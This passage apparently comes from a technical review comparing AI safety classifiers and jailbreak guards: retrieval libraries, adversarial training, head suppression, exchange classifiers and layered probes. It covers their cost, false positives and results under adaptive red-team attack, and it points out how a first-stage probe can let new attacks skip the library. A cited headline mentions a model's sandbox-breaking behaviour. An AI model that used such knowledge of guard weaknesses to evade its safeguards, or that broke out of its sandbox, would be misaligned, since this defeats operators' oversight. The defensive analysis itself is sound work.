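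The next version, Fable 5.1, arrived in September with a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, but Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were harmless or borderline, and better training made the safeguards much less inconvenient without weakening them.

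### Gains that don't depend on retrieval

These products rely on trained classifiers, but retrieval systems can borrow the same techniques, which makes it easy to credit retrieval with gains that come from those techniques. *RAG-Safe*, for example, combines retrieval from several different searches with paraphrased examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and with thresholds that favour catching harm. It keeps each paraphrase and its original together in either the training or the test data, so that the system can't score well by recognising a reworded copy.

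In a small test, ordinary retrieval systems caught 44% of the content that should have been flagged. The full package raised this recall to about 56% with either commercial or freely available components, so it still missed about 44% of the harmful content even with no attacker. Overall accuracy stayed at about 66%, so roughly as many new errors on other texts must have offset the gains on harmful ones. The extra examples and the thresholds probably account for much of the change, since the classifier without retrieval behaved similarly.

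### Speed, cost, errors and evidence

The next table compares the approaches. Its figures come from different tasks and tests, so they indicate only rough sizes and should not be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | Time to update | Added cost per text | False positives | Evidence from adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a library | Minutes to hours | A search and a longer input | Vary with the library's contents | Modest gains on ordinary tasks; mixed results for safety systems |
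| Training on altered text | Days to weeks | None | Depend on the data and the threshold | Strong in Anthropic's guards, weak in small models |
| Gradient-based training | Days to weeks | None | Overall accuracy steady in the toxicity study | None in the toxicity study |
| Suppressing heads | No retraining, but needs a set of successful attacks | None | Slightly fewer on Jigsaw, with much lower recall | None in the toxicity study |
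| Judging prompt and reply together | Days to weeks | About half as much again as separate guards | 0.038% of traffic refused | Two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts |
| Layered checks | Depends on the layers | About a fortieth of the exchange classifier's | 0.050% of traffic refused | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

Retrieval is clearly faster to update, but part of that advantage disappears when the policy itself changes. Much of Anthropic's biology update consisted of deciding what to allow, and an operator with a retrieval library would have to make the same decisions before relabelling its entries. A fast update is also less useful if it blocks fewer attacks. When Peng and colleagues had only one example of a new attack, fine-tuning a guard on imitations of it blocked more subsequent attacks than retrieving those imitations did.

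The cost of running a classifier depends more on the size of its models than on whether it uses retrieval. A small reader with a library can answer in milliseconds, while GuardrailAgent's repeated calls to a large model cost about $9,000 per million queries. Training on altered text doesn't change the running cost, but the operator has to pay for that training again at each update.

The low refusal rates in the table look better than the false positive rates in earlier sections partly because they measure something different. A guard that screens only for requests for help with weapons will rarely flag ordinary conversation, since few people mention weapons. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A hate speech classifier constantly receives borderline material, so it is unlikely to flag as few as one in 2,000 harmless texts.

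Anthropic's exchange classifiers and cascades have by far the strongest evidence under adaptive attack. No retrieval-augmented classifier described so far has faced anything comparable to thousands of hours of paid human effort. However, those tests covered a few weapons-related subjects, and attackers had to get detailed answers to many questions to succeed, whereas a moderation service can fail by missing a single abusive sentence. The study by Yu and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing retrieval with training under adaptive attack. Its small models were about 31% accurate whether attacked examples were stored for retrieval or used for training.

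### Which methods work with a library?

Training on altered text works well with retrieval if the retrieved examples are altered as well as the input. Guo and colleagues trained ADRAG this way, and training on altered examples produced most of its gain over a model without retrieval.

Gradient-based training fits less well with retrieval. It changes the numbers that represent the input but keeps the same retrieved examples, whereas rewording the input can change which examples are retrieved. A developer would have to turn the changed numbers into text and run the search again, which slows each training step. Suppressing attention heads has a related problem, because adding examples to the input changes what the heads do. A head that is harmful in an ordinary classifier might be the one that compares the input with its examples, so the developer would need to look for vulnerable heads with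 the retrieved examples in place.

An exchange classifier could use a library of labeled exchanges, each made up of a prompt and its reply. Given a disguised reply, it would then retrieve similar exchanges that had turned out to be harmful. But a single embedding of a short prompt and a long reply would mostly reflect the reply, so it might be better to search for each separately and combine the results. The classifier would also have to repeat the search as the reply grew, or wait until the reply was finished and lose the chance to stop it early.

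Layering a probe in front of retrieval is the easiest combination, because it makes slow retrieval affordable. If the probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to a system as expensive as GuardrailAgent, the cost would fall from $9,000 to about $500 per million queries, plus the negligible cost of the probe. However, the operator could not always stop a new attack quickly by adding an example to the library, because the example would have no effect if the probe judged the attack harmless and never sent it there.

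A similarity search in the first stage would avoid this problem. The system would pass an exchange to the second stage if the probe flagged it or if it closely matched a stored attack. New entries would take effect immediately, and a false match would lead to a second check instead of a wrongful refusal.
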